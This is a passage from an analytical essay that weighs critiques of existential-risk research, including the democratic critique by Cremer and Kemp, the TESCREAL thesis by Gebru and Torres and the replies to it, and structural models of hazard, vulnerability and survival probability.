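| Future of Life Institute's AI safety programme | Vitalik Buterin, among others | $25 million |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at its start | Open Philanthropy | $55 million |
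| Projects on global catastrophic risks | Open Philanthropy | over $37 million |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | Open Philanthropy | $99 million |
| Potential risks from AI | Open Philanthropy | $196 million |

The last three rows total at least $332 million from a single foundation, set up by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre where Kemp worked, and Musk sat on its advisory board. The 2024 chapter reprints the Open Philanthropy totals as of 1 December 2021, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute has since closed, so the table shows who built the field but is a poor guide to who pays for it in 2026.

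Rich donors' belief in a theory doesn't make it false, but it can keep the theory dominant regardless of its merits if researchers depend on those donors. Cremer and Kemp note that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had written a series of essays that strongly echoed the techno-utopian approach.

They expect the reply that scholars only explore ideas and don't govern anyone, and they answer that these scholars seek influence and are getting it. A report by the UN Secretary-General refers to existential risks, Boris Johnson cited Ord when he was British prime minister, and a London think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, brings researchers' advice to the British government. None of this gives the scholars the power to make decisions, but it goes well beyond academic discussion.

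Cremer and Kemp also argue that, since nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is unwise to let one unusual theory guide decisions about the whole species. Some longtermists have worked on moral uncertainty themselves, and one of their methods is to multiply the value at stake under each theory by the probability that the theory is true. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that only the eight billion people alive today matter, and you give total utilitarianism the remaining 1 per cent, with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake. The present counts for 0.99 × 8 × 10⁹, or about 8 × 10⁹ lives, and the future for 0.01 × 10¹⁶, or 10¹⁴. Total utilitarianism outweighs the other theory by more than 12,000 to one, even though you are almost certain it is wrong. This is why Cremer and Kemp don't trust the method to protect other views, and would rather consult more people.

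There is a case for leaving the field as it is. People work on what they value, so those who care most about the distant future naturally gather in the one small field devoted to it, while other outlooks predominate in medicine, poverty relief and nearly everything else. This division of labour is fair enough while the results stay in journals, but much less fair when a recommendation, such as worldwide surveillance, would change everybody's life. Legislation normally gives other interests a chance to object, so the critique applies most to advice that reaches officials privately.

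### A future that everyone shares

Cremer and Kemp define democracy as rule by a large and varied group of people with equal power, who deliberate together and then combine their preferences, for instance by voting. They treat democracy as a matter of degree. They want surveys, assemblies where citizens from around the world discuss the futures they prefer, a wider mix of researchers, and deliberative assemblies that examine proposals for reducing risk before governments adopt them.

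The simplest of their three arguments is that everyone bears the risk, so anyone who wants to exclude some people from the decision needs a compelling reason. The forum commenters asked how future generations are supposed to take part. If the future holds as many people as longtermists expect, a vote among the living leaves out nearly everyone affected. But longtermist researchers have no mandate from future people either, and have to use their own values to guess what those people would want. The difficulty is a reason to look for ways to represent future people in democratic procedures, but it doesn't give any particular group of living people the right to speak for them.

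### Do diverse groups judge better?

Cremer and Kemp also argue that democracy gives more accurate answers. They rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which they take to show that a diverse group will beat a less diverse one even if its members are individually less accurate. In the title of their 2004 paper, Hong and Page claim only that groups of diverse problem solvers "can" outperform groups of high-ability ones.

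In their theorem, each person starts from a possible solution and improves it until he or she gets stuck, and then somebody else takes over. Imagine four solutions worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. Anna can get from 1 or 2 straight to 4, but she gets stuck at 3. Ben gets stuck at 1 and 2, but he can get from 3 to 4. If every starting point is equally likely, Anna averages 3.75 points and Ben 2.75. Two people who think exactly like Anna still average 3.75, because they get stuck in the same place, while Anna and Ben together always reach 4, because each can continue from where the other gets stuck.

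The general result depends on similar conditions. Whenever one person gets stuck short of the best solution, someone else in the pool must be able to improve on theirs. The pool must also be so large that its top performers are all copies of the best one, like the two Annas, which real experts are not. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is mathematically trivial and that Hong and Page had no good grounds for equating its quantities with human attributes.

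The theorem also requires everybody to rank the solutions in the same way, so that Anna agrees 4 is better than 3 once Ben has found it. This condition is more damaging to Cremer and Kemp's use of the theorem, because their case for democracy begins from the fact that people disagree about which futures are good. The theorem therefore can't help to choose between futures, although it might help with factual questions, such as how a power failure could spread. Even there, the group has to recognise a better answer when it sees one, which is difficult with predictions about human extinction because they get no feedback.

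Landemore extends Hong and Page's work to argue that inclusive democracies will, on average, choose better than a wise few, but her argument has the same limits. Cremer and Kemp also cite promising results from deliberative assemblies around the world. Such results can show that ordinary people deliberate well, but that doesn't show they can judge the probability of something that has never happened.

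A more modest version of the critique still holds, which is that moral philosophers from a few universities probably share some blind spots, and that historians, epidemiologists and disaster researchers would find some of them. This is a good reason to hire more kinds of expert, but a weaker reason to expect better forecasts from a random sample of citizens.

### A check on extreme measures

Finally, Cremer and Kemp argue that democracy limits harm. They think ordinary citizens would be extremely unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic utopia, a trade that Bostrom's arithmetic could justify, because voters don't want to be among the billion. They add that democracies prevent famines, though not malnutrition, that they make war less likely, and that giving women the vote reduced violent conflict further. Citizens' assemblies on climate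 change have proposed sweeping measures, including laws against the mass destruction of ecosystems.

The exception for malnutrition suggests that voters respond well to sudden, visible disasters at home but less well to slow ones. An engineered pandemic is invisible until it starts. Foreigners and future people don't vote. If Shulman and Thornley's calculations are right, the US government also spends far less on preventing catastrophes than its own citizens' safety would justify, so democracy hasn't protected Americans especially well from this kind of danger.

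Cremer and Kemp mention that many people consider the public too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They count this in democracy's favour because it shows that citizens take danger seriously. But if the public is too cautious about these technologies, it is good at restraining risk-taking and poor at judging which technologies are dangerous. That would support giving citizens a veto over drastic measures much more than it would support letting them decide what researchers study.

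### How the field received the paper

In their forum post, Cremer and Kemp described the paper as the most emotionally draining they had ever written, and said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. It had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected them to be sceptical. Some reviewers helped generously. Cremer and Kemp said that others, often senior scholars, denied that any techno-utopian approach dominated the field and then tried to prevent the paper's publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether that fear was warranted.

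MacAskill replied that it pained him to hear this. He said he was keen to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and invited people to send him proposals. Another funder said that the paper wouldn't count against its authors or their institutions in his decisions, and a third said that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These assurances are evidence against a policy of retaliation, but they don't contradict Cremer and Kemp's account, because researchers who are afraid for their grants may silence each other without any funder asking them to. Cremer and Kemp named nobody, and their account rests on their word.

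The most detailed criticism in the thread was that Cremer and Kemp attempt too much and often just assert, with a citation or two, that there is a case against the techno-utopian approach when they should argue it. The commenter was particularly annoyed that they call the advantages of differential technological development (speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones) "unclear" without discussing the arguments for it. A defender replied that Cremer and Kemp weren't trying to refute the techno-utopian approach, and could show that a lack of diversity does harm without proving anybody wrong.

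Both have a point. The complaint about definitions doesn't depend on refuting the approach's values, or on how many researchers hold them. But Cremer and Kemp also call the approach flawed and dangerous, and to support those charges they need to rebut the best case for it.

The post ended with a list of reforms, the first of which was to break up large funding bodies. Only the funders could easily do this, and they would be handing their money to people who don't share their aims. Other reforms included protecting whistle-blowers, making grant decisions openly, and funding critics. These would require the funders to give up far less, and MacAskill had already offered money for critics.

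## The ideological critique: eugenics, utopia and the race to build human-level AI

Cremer and Kemp complain that a few people's values determine what counts as a risk to everybody. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think those values are bad. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres is a philosopher who was a longtermist until about 2019. In April 2024, they published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday*, asking why so many organisations want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most tasks. They trace the goal to a family of ideologies descended from the Anglo-American eugenics movement. They also say that the eugenicists' prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to evade accountability for harm.

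### Seven ideologies

TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies. *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, Globaia's illustrated guide to the paper, describes them roughly as follows.

| Component | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to move beyond present human biology | An essay by the biologist Julian Huxley, 1957 |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and vitality should expand without limit, helped by free markets | The Extropy Institute, 1988 |
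| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass us and change the world faster than we can follow | The word dates from 1991; Ray Kurzweil's bestseller from 2005 |
| Cosmism, in its modern form | Our descendants, many of them digital, should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is one of the most important things to reason about | The blog LessWrong, 2009 |
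| Effective altruism | We should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Oxford, late 2010s |

"Rationalism" here means an online community, not the philosophy of Descartes.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists Gebru and Torres's four reasons for treating the seven ideologies as a bundle. They argue that the ideologies share a history and many of their members, promise both a utopia and an apocalypse, have followers who hold discriminatory attitudes, and have great influence, largely through rich technologists.

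These movements share members. Nick Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and later helped create longtermism. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another former Extropian, founded LessWrong and the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Gebru and Torres describe the utopia in which AGI ends disease and poverty and the apocalypse in which it kills us as two sides of the same coin, because each can become a reason to build AGI. People who expect the utopia want to reach it, while people who fear the apocalypse may want careful developers to build AGI before careless ones do.

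### From Galton to AGI

The Victorian scientist Francis Galton argued in 1869 that people inherit their natural abilities, and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock. Positive eugenics meant encouraging supposedly superior people to have more children, while negative eugenics meant stopping supposedly inferior people from having any. California sterilised some 20,000 people against their will between 1909 and 1979, and Nazi Germany used California's programme as a model.

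Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. They date the second to the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation, without controlling who had children with whom. Supporters of the second wave say they have nothing in common with the old eugenicists, since people would choose enhancements for themselves or their families. Gebru and Torres doubt this, pointing to Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that humanity could "transcend itself" by controlling heredity, and who became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

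They trace the lineage from transhumanism to AGI. Goertzel, a transhumanist who wanted to create "transhuman AGI", co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007. In their view, the ambition to breed better humans has become an ambition to build a superior being.

### Systems for defined tasks

Gebru and Torres also argue that AGI can't be tested as engineers test most products, against the job it is meant to do, because nobody agrees on what AGI is or what it is for. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", whereas Goertzel and his co-editor wanted a program with its own worries and feelings. Without a defined job, testers can't list the ways a system might fail.

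Gebru and Torres cite Meta's Galactica as one example, which the company advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because it was giving users authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres would rather researchers built tools with a clear purpose, such as translating a particular language.

None of this depends on eugenics, and *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering what makes a research goal scientifically worthwhile. An obvious reply is that testers can check a general system on hundreds of particular tasks and its makers can restrict it to those it passes. That helps with a system a hospital uses for one purpose, but much less with a public chatbot, whose users will find purposes nobody tested.

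### What Torres, Crary and Becker add

Torres had already published much of the historical case. *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century* (Torres, 2023), a series of essays for the magazine *Truthdig*, ended by explaining the acronym and arguing that AI's boosters and doomers have common origins. Torres later extended this argument to effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page about the paper, quotes Torres's view that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and accelerationist, described himself on Twitter for a while as a "TESCREAList", though it's hard to know how seriously he meant it.

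In *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Alice Crary uses "ideology" as critical theorists do, for ideas that protect an unjust order by obscuring how it works. She argues that longtermists present threats to humanity as problems for well-funded experts to solve, and so divert attention from the economic system behind many of those threats. This charge could be true even if longtermism had no connection to eugenics.

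Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that settling Mars, uploading minds and growing without limit all face severe scientific obstacles. He thinks technologists believe in these futures partly because the belief is convenient. It reduces every problem to a technical one, makes the growth of their companies look like a service to humanity, and offers an escape from death. Rich people might therefore adopt such ideas after they became rich, which bears on whether the ideas caused the AI race.

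### The replies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan accepts that the TESCREAL concept has some use. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks any delay would cause deaths, yet they share assumptions that most people don't. Both think that human minds aren't unique, that AI will help determine the course of history, and that intelligences descended from us should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about almost everything but would seem to a medieval peasant to share one creed, liberal democracy.

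Brennan objects that Torres infers shared beliefs from shared premises, as if anyone who held one of the seven views held all of them. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space.

Torres also treats disturbing thought experiments as evidence of what longtermists might do. In one, Yudkowsky argues that torturing one person is better than letting an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan replies that analytic moral philosophy is full of repugnant cases, which philosophers use to test their principles, and that nobody will ever face this choice. But Brennan admits that effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of philosophy's conclusions, and that this is the source of the danger. Most of them stop following the arguments at some point, which they call "getting off the crazy train", and have trouble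 explaining why they stopped there. So Torres has a point, since a person who can't justify a limit may find it hard to defend against a clever argument for crossing it.

Brennan thinks the real disagreement over priorities is about facts. People will worry about AI if they believe it might kill us within 30 years, and otherwise they will worry more about something else. This seems right for a large and imminent risk, and Shulman and Thornley made a similar case from the interests of people alive today. For a small risk, the philosophy matters a great deal, because a total utilitarian would still fund work to reduce it when someone who counts only present people would not.

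Finally, Brennan criticizes the alternative Torres proposes. In essays, Torres has called for humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and for an end to economic growth. Brennan points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, and asks what would happen to premature babies in a society that had given up trying to control nature. In Brennan's view, Torres also has a utopia but is vaguer about it. That is a fair criticism of those essays, but it doesn't apply to the 2024 paper, which recommends that researchers build different technology rather than stop.

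James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They call the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Extropians, for example, want free markets to shape the future, while Hughes, a transhumanist, wants democratic governments to do it. On Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), the two discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it. The left leaves the subject to billionaires if it treats all talk of a radically better technological future as suspect.

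Gebru and Torres don't allege secret coordination, which a conspiracy theory usually involves. Most of their evidence is manifestos, investments and grants that anyone can look up, and they say that many people working on AGI don't hold these views. Still, the charge that their thesis is a conspiracy theory has some basis. If both agreement and disagreement between two people count as signs of a shared ideology, it's hard to see what would count against the thesis. Some of the people it groups together also don't recognise the association. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has said that he has never met a cosmist.

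Torres has answered that not everyone who identifies with one of the letters is a TESCREAList. An effective altruist who cares only about global poverty or animal welfare, for instance, isn't one. On this reading, the label names a tradition, like socialism, whose members draw on common ideas and argue about them, without having to accept them all. This makes the thesis easier to defend but less informative about individuals, because we can't infer which of a tradition's ideas someone accepts from the fact that they belong to it.

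It also leaves the thesis with separate claims about history, present attitudes and what motivates AI companies, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Does the tradition descend from eugenics?

Transhumanism grew partly out of eugenics. Julian Huxley belonged to the eugenics movement, and he used the new word "transhumanism" for an aim he shared with it.

The connection to eugenics gets weaker further along the acronym. The Extropians knew about the association, and some of them worried on their mailing list in 1996 that journalists would call them "neo-eugenics, racist, neo-nazi". Rationalism is linked to eugenics mainly through people, such as Yudkowsky, who had been Extropians. Effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty, and Torres accepted in the history written with Beard that it doesn't require transhumanism. Longtermists also inherited ideas from utilitarians such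 as Sidgwick, who had their own reasons for thinking extinction would be terrible.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a paper on the quarrel between researchers in AI ethics and those in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), reports a broader claim by some critics that all concerns about alignment are fundamentally rooted in eugenics. That can't be right, because Alan Turing said in 1951, decades before there were any Extropians, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

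Even where an idea does descend from eugenics, that may not matter. Galton also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, and a doctor who uses it to study lung cancer isn't practising eugenics. An argument's origin is irrelevant if we can check its premises ourselves. Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* depends on how many people the future could hold and whether their lives should count, and his biography doesn't help answer either question.

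An idea's origin matters when it was part of our reason for believing the idea. If I trust a claim because it seems obvious to everybody I know, and then learn that a prejudice made it seem obvious to us, I have lost my reason for believing it, though it may still be true. Parts of the techno-utopian approach rest on this sort of judgement. Many transhumanists find it obvious that vastly greater intelligence would make life vastly better, but they belong to a community that prizes intelligence. The history of these ideas is a good reason for them to re-examine that belief, but a much weaker reason to reject research on pandemics.

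*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the language that critics of TESCREAL use about utopia and apocalypse to theological debates of the early and mid twentieth century. If a position's origins were enough to discredit it, both the critics' position and the one they criticize would be discredited.

### Are discriminatory attitudes widespread?

Torres collected much of the evidence in a January 2023 Truthdig essay, *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. The essay begins with a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. When Bostrom learned that Torres had found the email, he published an apology. He called his use of the slur repulsive, but said he would leave it to others to debate whether genes play any role in differences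 between groups. Torres argues that Bostrom never clearly withdrew the original claim.

Torres also cites Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity will slowly become less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children. Bostrom was less alarmed than this suggests. He said that IQ scores had been rising and that human evolution is too slow for the effect to matter before other developments overtake it. One of those developments was genetic engineering that would let parents choose genes associated with intelligence, so the passage also supports the charge that he looked to a new kind of eugenics for a remedy.

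Cremer revealed in 2023 that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a scheme for scoring people by their expected long-term value. In a passage that Globaia reproduces, she says that a person with an IQ of 100 would lose points, because points could only be earned above 120. The scheme gave low scores to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest scores to those working on AI. An IQ of 100 is average by definition, so the scheme would have deducted points from at least half the population.

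In the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, written mostly by Bostrom, transhumanists condemn both the coercion and the racial and class assumptions of twentieth-century eugenics. The difference between coercion and choice matters, because sterilising a woman against her will violates her rights and offering her a genetic test doesn't. But free choices can still do harm when many people make the same one. If most wealthy parents selected embryos for intelligence, for example, other parents might feel they had to follow, and people with intellectual disabilities might become less welcome.

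The evidence doesn't show that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive" in these communities, as Gebru and Torres say. Torres's examples span more than two decades and come from a fairly small number of prominent people. Nobody chose the examples at random or compared them with statements by, say, economists or surgeons of the same generation. The examples do show that some leading figures took hereditary explanations of group differences seriously and kept their standing. That is bad enough to need an answer, but a survey would better show how common such views are.

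### Does ideology or profit drive the AGI race?

Jaiswal quotes Gebru and Torres as saying that these ideologies "drive the AGI race even though not everyone associated with the goal" accepts them. The early histories of three leading companies give this claim a good deal of support.

- **DeepMind** began in London in 2010. One of its founders, Shane Legg, had suggested the term "artificial general intelligence". Another, Demis Hassabis, approached the investor Peter Thiel at Thiel's mansion after the Singularity Summit, a conference on superhuman AI. Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn all put in money, and Google bought the company in 2014.
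- **OpenAI** began in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion from Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others. Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist foundation, gave it $30 million in 2017.
- **Anthropic** began in 2021, when former OpenAI vice-presidents left to start it. It raised $704 million within a year, $500 million of it from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

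Investing in AGI was odd in 2010, because earlier grand promises about AI had ended in disappointment and researchers had avoided the subject for decades. An investor who expected the singularity had a reason to fund DeepMind that ordinary investors lacked. Anthropic's first-year funding also fits the thesis, since Bankman-Fried's companies supplied 71 per cent of it. But those companies were buying a stake in Anthropic, and an effective altruist who hopes to get rich and give the money away has a commercial motive as well as an ideological one.

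Lists of this kind also need checking. Globaia's record of where the money went lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under xAI, Musk's AI company, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

Commercial investment later dwarfed this early support. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI reached a reported $10 billion in 2023, more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant, after ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months. Investors could want a share of such a product without believing in the singularity. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economic value, and Hendrix (2025), in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, notes that experts at Meta and Anthropic quibble with the term even though many researchers share the goal. Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, written by a futurist, adds that in his experience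 longtermist arguments don't guide the daily decisions of people in Silicon Valley. This is one person's impression, but it's what we would expect of a large industry.

The ideological explanation also has trouble accounting for the race, because Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* puts safety far ahead of speed. A longtermist who thinks AGI might kill everyone therefore has a very strong reason to go slowly. Longtermism would lead them to race only if they also believed that somebody else would build AGI anyway. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that longtermism can motivate criticism of AGI or make AGI look necessary for humanity's future.

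Andreessen's 2023 manifesto is not clearly longtermist. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats it as an example of longtermist obligation because he says that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". But the deaths he mentions are from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Someone who cared only about people alive today could make the same argument, and Andreessen, as an investor in AI companies, has an obvious interest in making it.

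These ideas may now matter most as a justification. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), an analysis of two essays on AGI, argues that such writing presents the decisions of particular firms and investors as the next step in human history, one that nobody chose and nobody can reasonably oppose. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's work, argues that fear of an apocalypse has encouraged people to try to be the first to build AGI. Executives can sincerely believe these stories and also profit from them, so it may not be very useful to ask whether belief or profit motivates them.

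Governments also support the race to build AGI because of national rivalry, a motive distinct from both TESCREAL ideology and the simple desire for profit. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, the United States under both Biden and Trump acted as the race's "chief enabler", using investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to keep American firms ahead.

The ideological explanation is therefore strongest for the period when AGI was unfashionable and a few believers funded the research. It is a much weaker explanation for the scale of the race since 2023, when a company could pursue AGI for the money alone.

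## The structural critique: how political and economic choices create hazards

Structural critics think the danger from nearly every serious threat to humanity depends partly on political and economic choices, and that researchers on existential risk have paid too little attention to this. If companies can pursue AGI for the money alone, for example, how dangerous it turns out to be depends partly on who profits from it, who regulates the companies and whom they are racing. Cremer and Kemp complain that the techno-utopian approach often treats hazards as exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the society at risk, as an asteroid does. Most of the hazards that worry the field are endogenous, because their size depends on what people, firms and states choose to do.

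The field's own figures support this. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess that natural hazards pose an existential risk of at most about 0.05 per cent a century. Ord's estimate for all hazards, one in six, is more than 300 times as high. Almost all of the difference comes from climate change, nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and AI.

Critics complain that the best-known texts on existential risk rarely ask what drives people to build dangerous technologies. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", for example, is that if technological development doesn't stop, humanity will eventually acquire every important basic capability. Whether he is right depends largely on the record of bans and pauses, but a researcher who assumes the conjecture is true has little reason to ask why a particular firm or laboratory took up a dangerous project.

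### An asteroid and a pathogen

Human decisions don't create asteroids, but we have some control over whether one kills us, because astronomers can look for them and engineers might deflect them. An engineered pathogen, by contrast, exists only if somebody pays for it, and we can trace it back through the series of decisions that produced it.

One such choice is which research to fund. The US National Institutes of Health paid for experiments, published in 2012, in which scientists altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. Competition also creates hazards. Laboratories have a reason to hurry because whoever publishes first gets the credit, and governments have a reason to develop pathogens as weapons if they think their rivals are doing so. Regulators decide how much care laboratories must take, but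 American rules on such research have mostly been conditions on federal grants, so a privately funded laboratory could escape them.

Secrecy makes all of this worse. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and secretly expanded its weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, officials blamed tainted meat.

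Structural critics want to know which of these decisions would turn Ord's 3 per cent for engineered pandemics into 1 per cent, or 10.

### Hazard, vulnerability, exposure and response

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrowed a model from disaster research that helps with such questions:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is a source of danger, a vulnerability is a weakness that makes a society more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the point of contact between the two. An earthquake, for example, puts a city at risk only if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings or institutions are too weak to withstand it.

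Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk, so human choices can reduce the risk even from a hazard that people can't control. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this decade of a solar storm strong enough to wreck power grids, half the world's grids would be in its path, and 40 per cent of those would fail. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 per cent of the world's grids. If engineers strengthened the grids so that only 20 per cent of those in the storm's path would fail, the expected loss would drop to 1 per cent.

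Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities partly by how people bring them about. Some come from being human, such as our need for food and air. Others come from omission, such as our failure to build a defence against asteroids when we could. Others come from negligence, as when farmers worldwide rely on a few staple crops that one disease could destroy. Governments keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. For example, the United States keeps missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, although warning systems can give false alarms. The economist Kenneth Boulding observed that nuclear weapons with no chance of going off wouldn't deter anybody, so deterrence requires some risk of disaster.

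The "boring" apocalypses in Liu and colleagues' title are slow collapses in which ordinary weaknesses build up until a fairly small shock is enough to cause catastrophe. They still think hazards are worth studying, and they accept that a few, such as a physics experiment that made our part of the universe uninhabitable, would kill us however well we had organised society.

Cremer and Kemp add a fourth determinant, response, because measures against one danger can create another. They take it from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, gives an imaginary history of extinction in which all four determinants play a part:

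1. By 2075 the world has warmed by 4°C, and a hurricane too strong for today's scale hits New York. This is the initial hazard.
2. In response, NATO injects particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. This masks the warming only for as long as the injections continue.
3. International tensions rise, and disinformation has already left many societies close to unrest. These vulnerabilities help turn a quarrel over the injections into a nuclear war.
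4. A nuclear winter puts the injection system out of action. The warming it had been masking returns within decades, so the response to the first hazard has produced a second one.
5. The few billion survivors are exposed to the heat, to new diseases from animals on the move, and to a modified smallpox virus that escaped when staff evacuated a laboratory.
6. They can't restart the injections, because earlier generations have used up the fossil fuels that were easy to reach. This is another vulnerability. The last human being dies near Dunedin in New Zealand.

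Kemp calls this speculative. He argues that a more equal and cooperative world might have survived the same warming, so it is misleading to ask whether climate change by itself is an existential risk. But many things have to go wrong in this story. If it has ten links, and each has an even chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of about one in a thousand. Kemp could reply, correctly, that there are many other chains, but then somebody has to estimate their combined probability. He and Cremer warn that a field looking for one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction", and this could easily happen to a field looking for chains of hazards too.

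The ruins of Caracol, a Mayan city-state, are better evidence that vulnerability matters. The city survived one drought with few signs of breakdown, but a similar drought later coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. Kemp thinks the biggest difference was that war and inequality were tearing the city apart by the time of the second drought. Comparing the city with itself rules out many other explanations, but we can't tell from two droughts whether the war or the inequality did the damage.

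Ord anticipated part of this criticism. In *The Precipice*, he uses "risk factor" for anything that raises existential risk without directly causing catastrophe. His main example is war between great powers, and he guesses that the prospect of it adds more than a percentage point to existential risk over the next century. Cremer and Kemp answer that he still gives direct risks priority, and that nobody understands society well enough to separate them so neatly from risk factors. They may be right about that, but a funder with a limited budget still has to set priorities, and knowing that everything interacts doesn't help her much. Liu and colleagues admit that their approach makes it harder to work out what to do.

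### The hazard rate and the growth model

The distinction between exogenous and endogenous hazards also matters for the mathematics of survival. Statisticians use "hazard rate" for the yearly risk of catastrophe to a civilisation that has survived so far. The term covers the whole risk, including vulnerability, exposure and response. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the probability of surviving until time T is

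S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt).

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period. If the rate is constant, the integral is h × T. At 0.2 per cent a year for a century, that is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is exp(−0.2), or about 82 per cent. This is close to the chance of survival implied by Ord's estimate of a one in six risk. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of survival is about 90 per cent.

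For an exogenous hazard, we take h as given and, in the simplest case, as constant. For an endogenous one, h depends on technology and policy, so we can't forecast it without forecasting what people will do. Suppose governments halve an annual rate of 0.2 per cent, but only after 50 years. The integral of h over a century is then 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and the chance of survival is 86 per cent, about four percentage points lower than if they had halved the rate at once.

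Ord's estimate is already of this second kind. He has said that his figure of one in six allows for people taking the risks more seriously, and that it would be about one in three if they carried on as usual. He therefore doesn't treat the risk as fixed, though readers can't tell this from the figure alone.

The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell build the same idea into a formal model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). In their model, better technology makes people richer but also tends to raise the hazard rate, which people can lower by giving up some consumption. As they get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The hazard rate can therefore rise for a while and then fall, as pollution has in some growing economies.

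To see how that could happen, let A be the level of technology and x the share of possible consumption that people keep, so that they consume A × x. Suppose the hazard rate is proportional to A × x². If technology doubles and people don't change their behaviour, the hazard rate doubles. But if they halve x, they consume as much as before, and the hazard rate falls to half its original level, because 2 × ¼ = ½.

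Aschenbrenner and Trammell conclude that faster growth across the whole economy usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. Faster growth shortens the time we spend at each dangerous level of technology and lets people afford to pay for safety sooner. They allow for exceptions when policy is bad enough or when speed is itself dangerous.

The model shows that longtermists don't have to treat risk as exogenous. But its optimistic result depends on someone choosing policy sensibly on behalf of everybody, and structural critics think the people who choose often gain from the danger and bear little of the harm. If they are right, the actual world may be one of the exceptions to that result.

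### Who produces the risk

Kemp calls the organisations that produce catastrophic threats the "Agents of Doom". In an interview quoted in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he says that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from "a very small number of secretive, highly wealthy, powerful groups". He names the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry, and denies that humanity as a whole or human nature is to blame.

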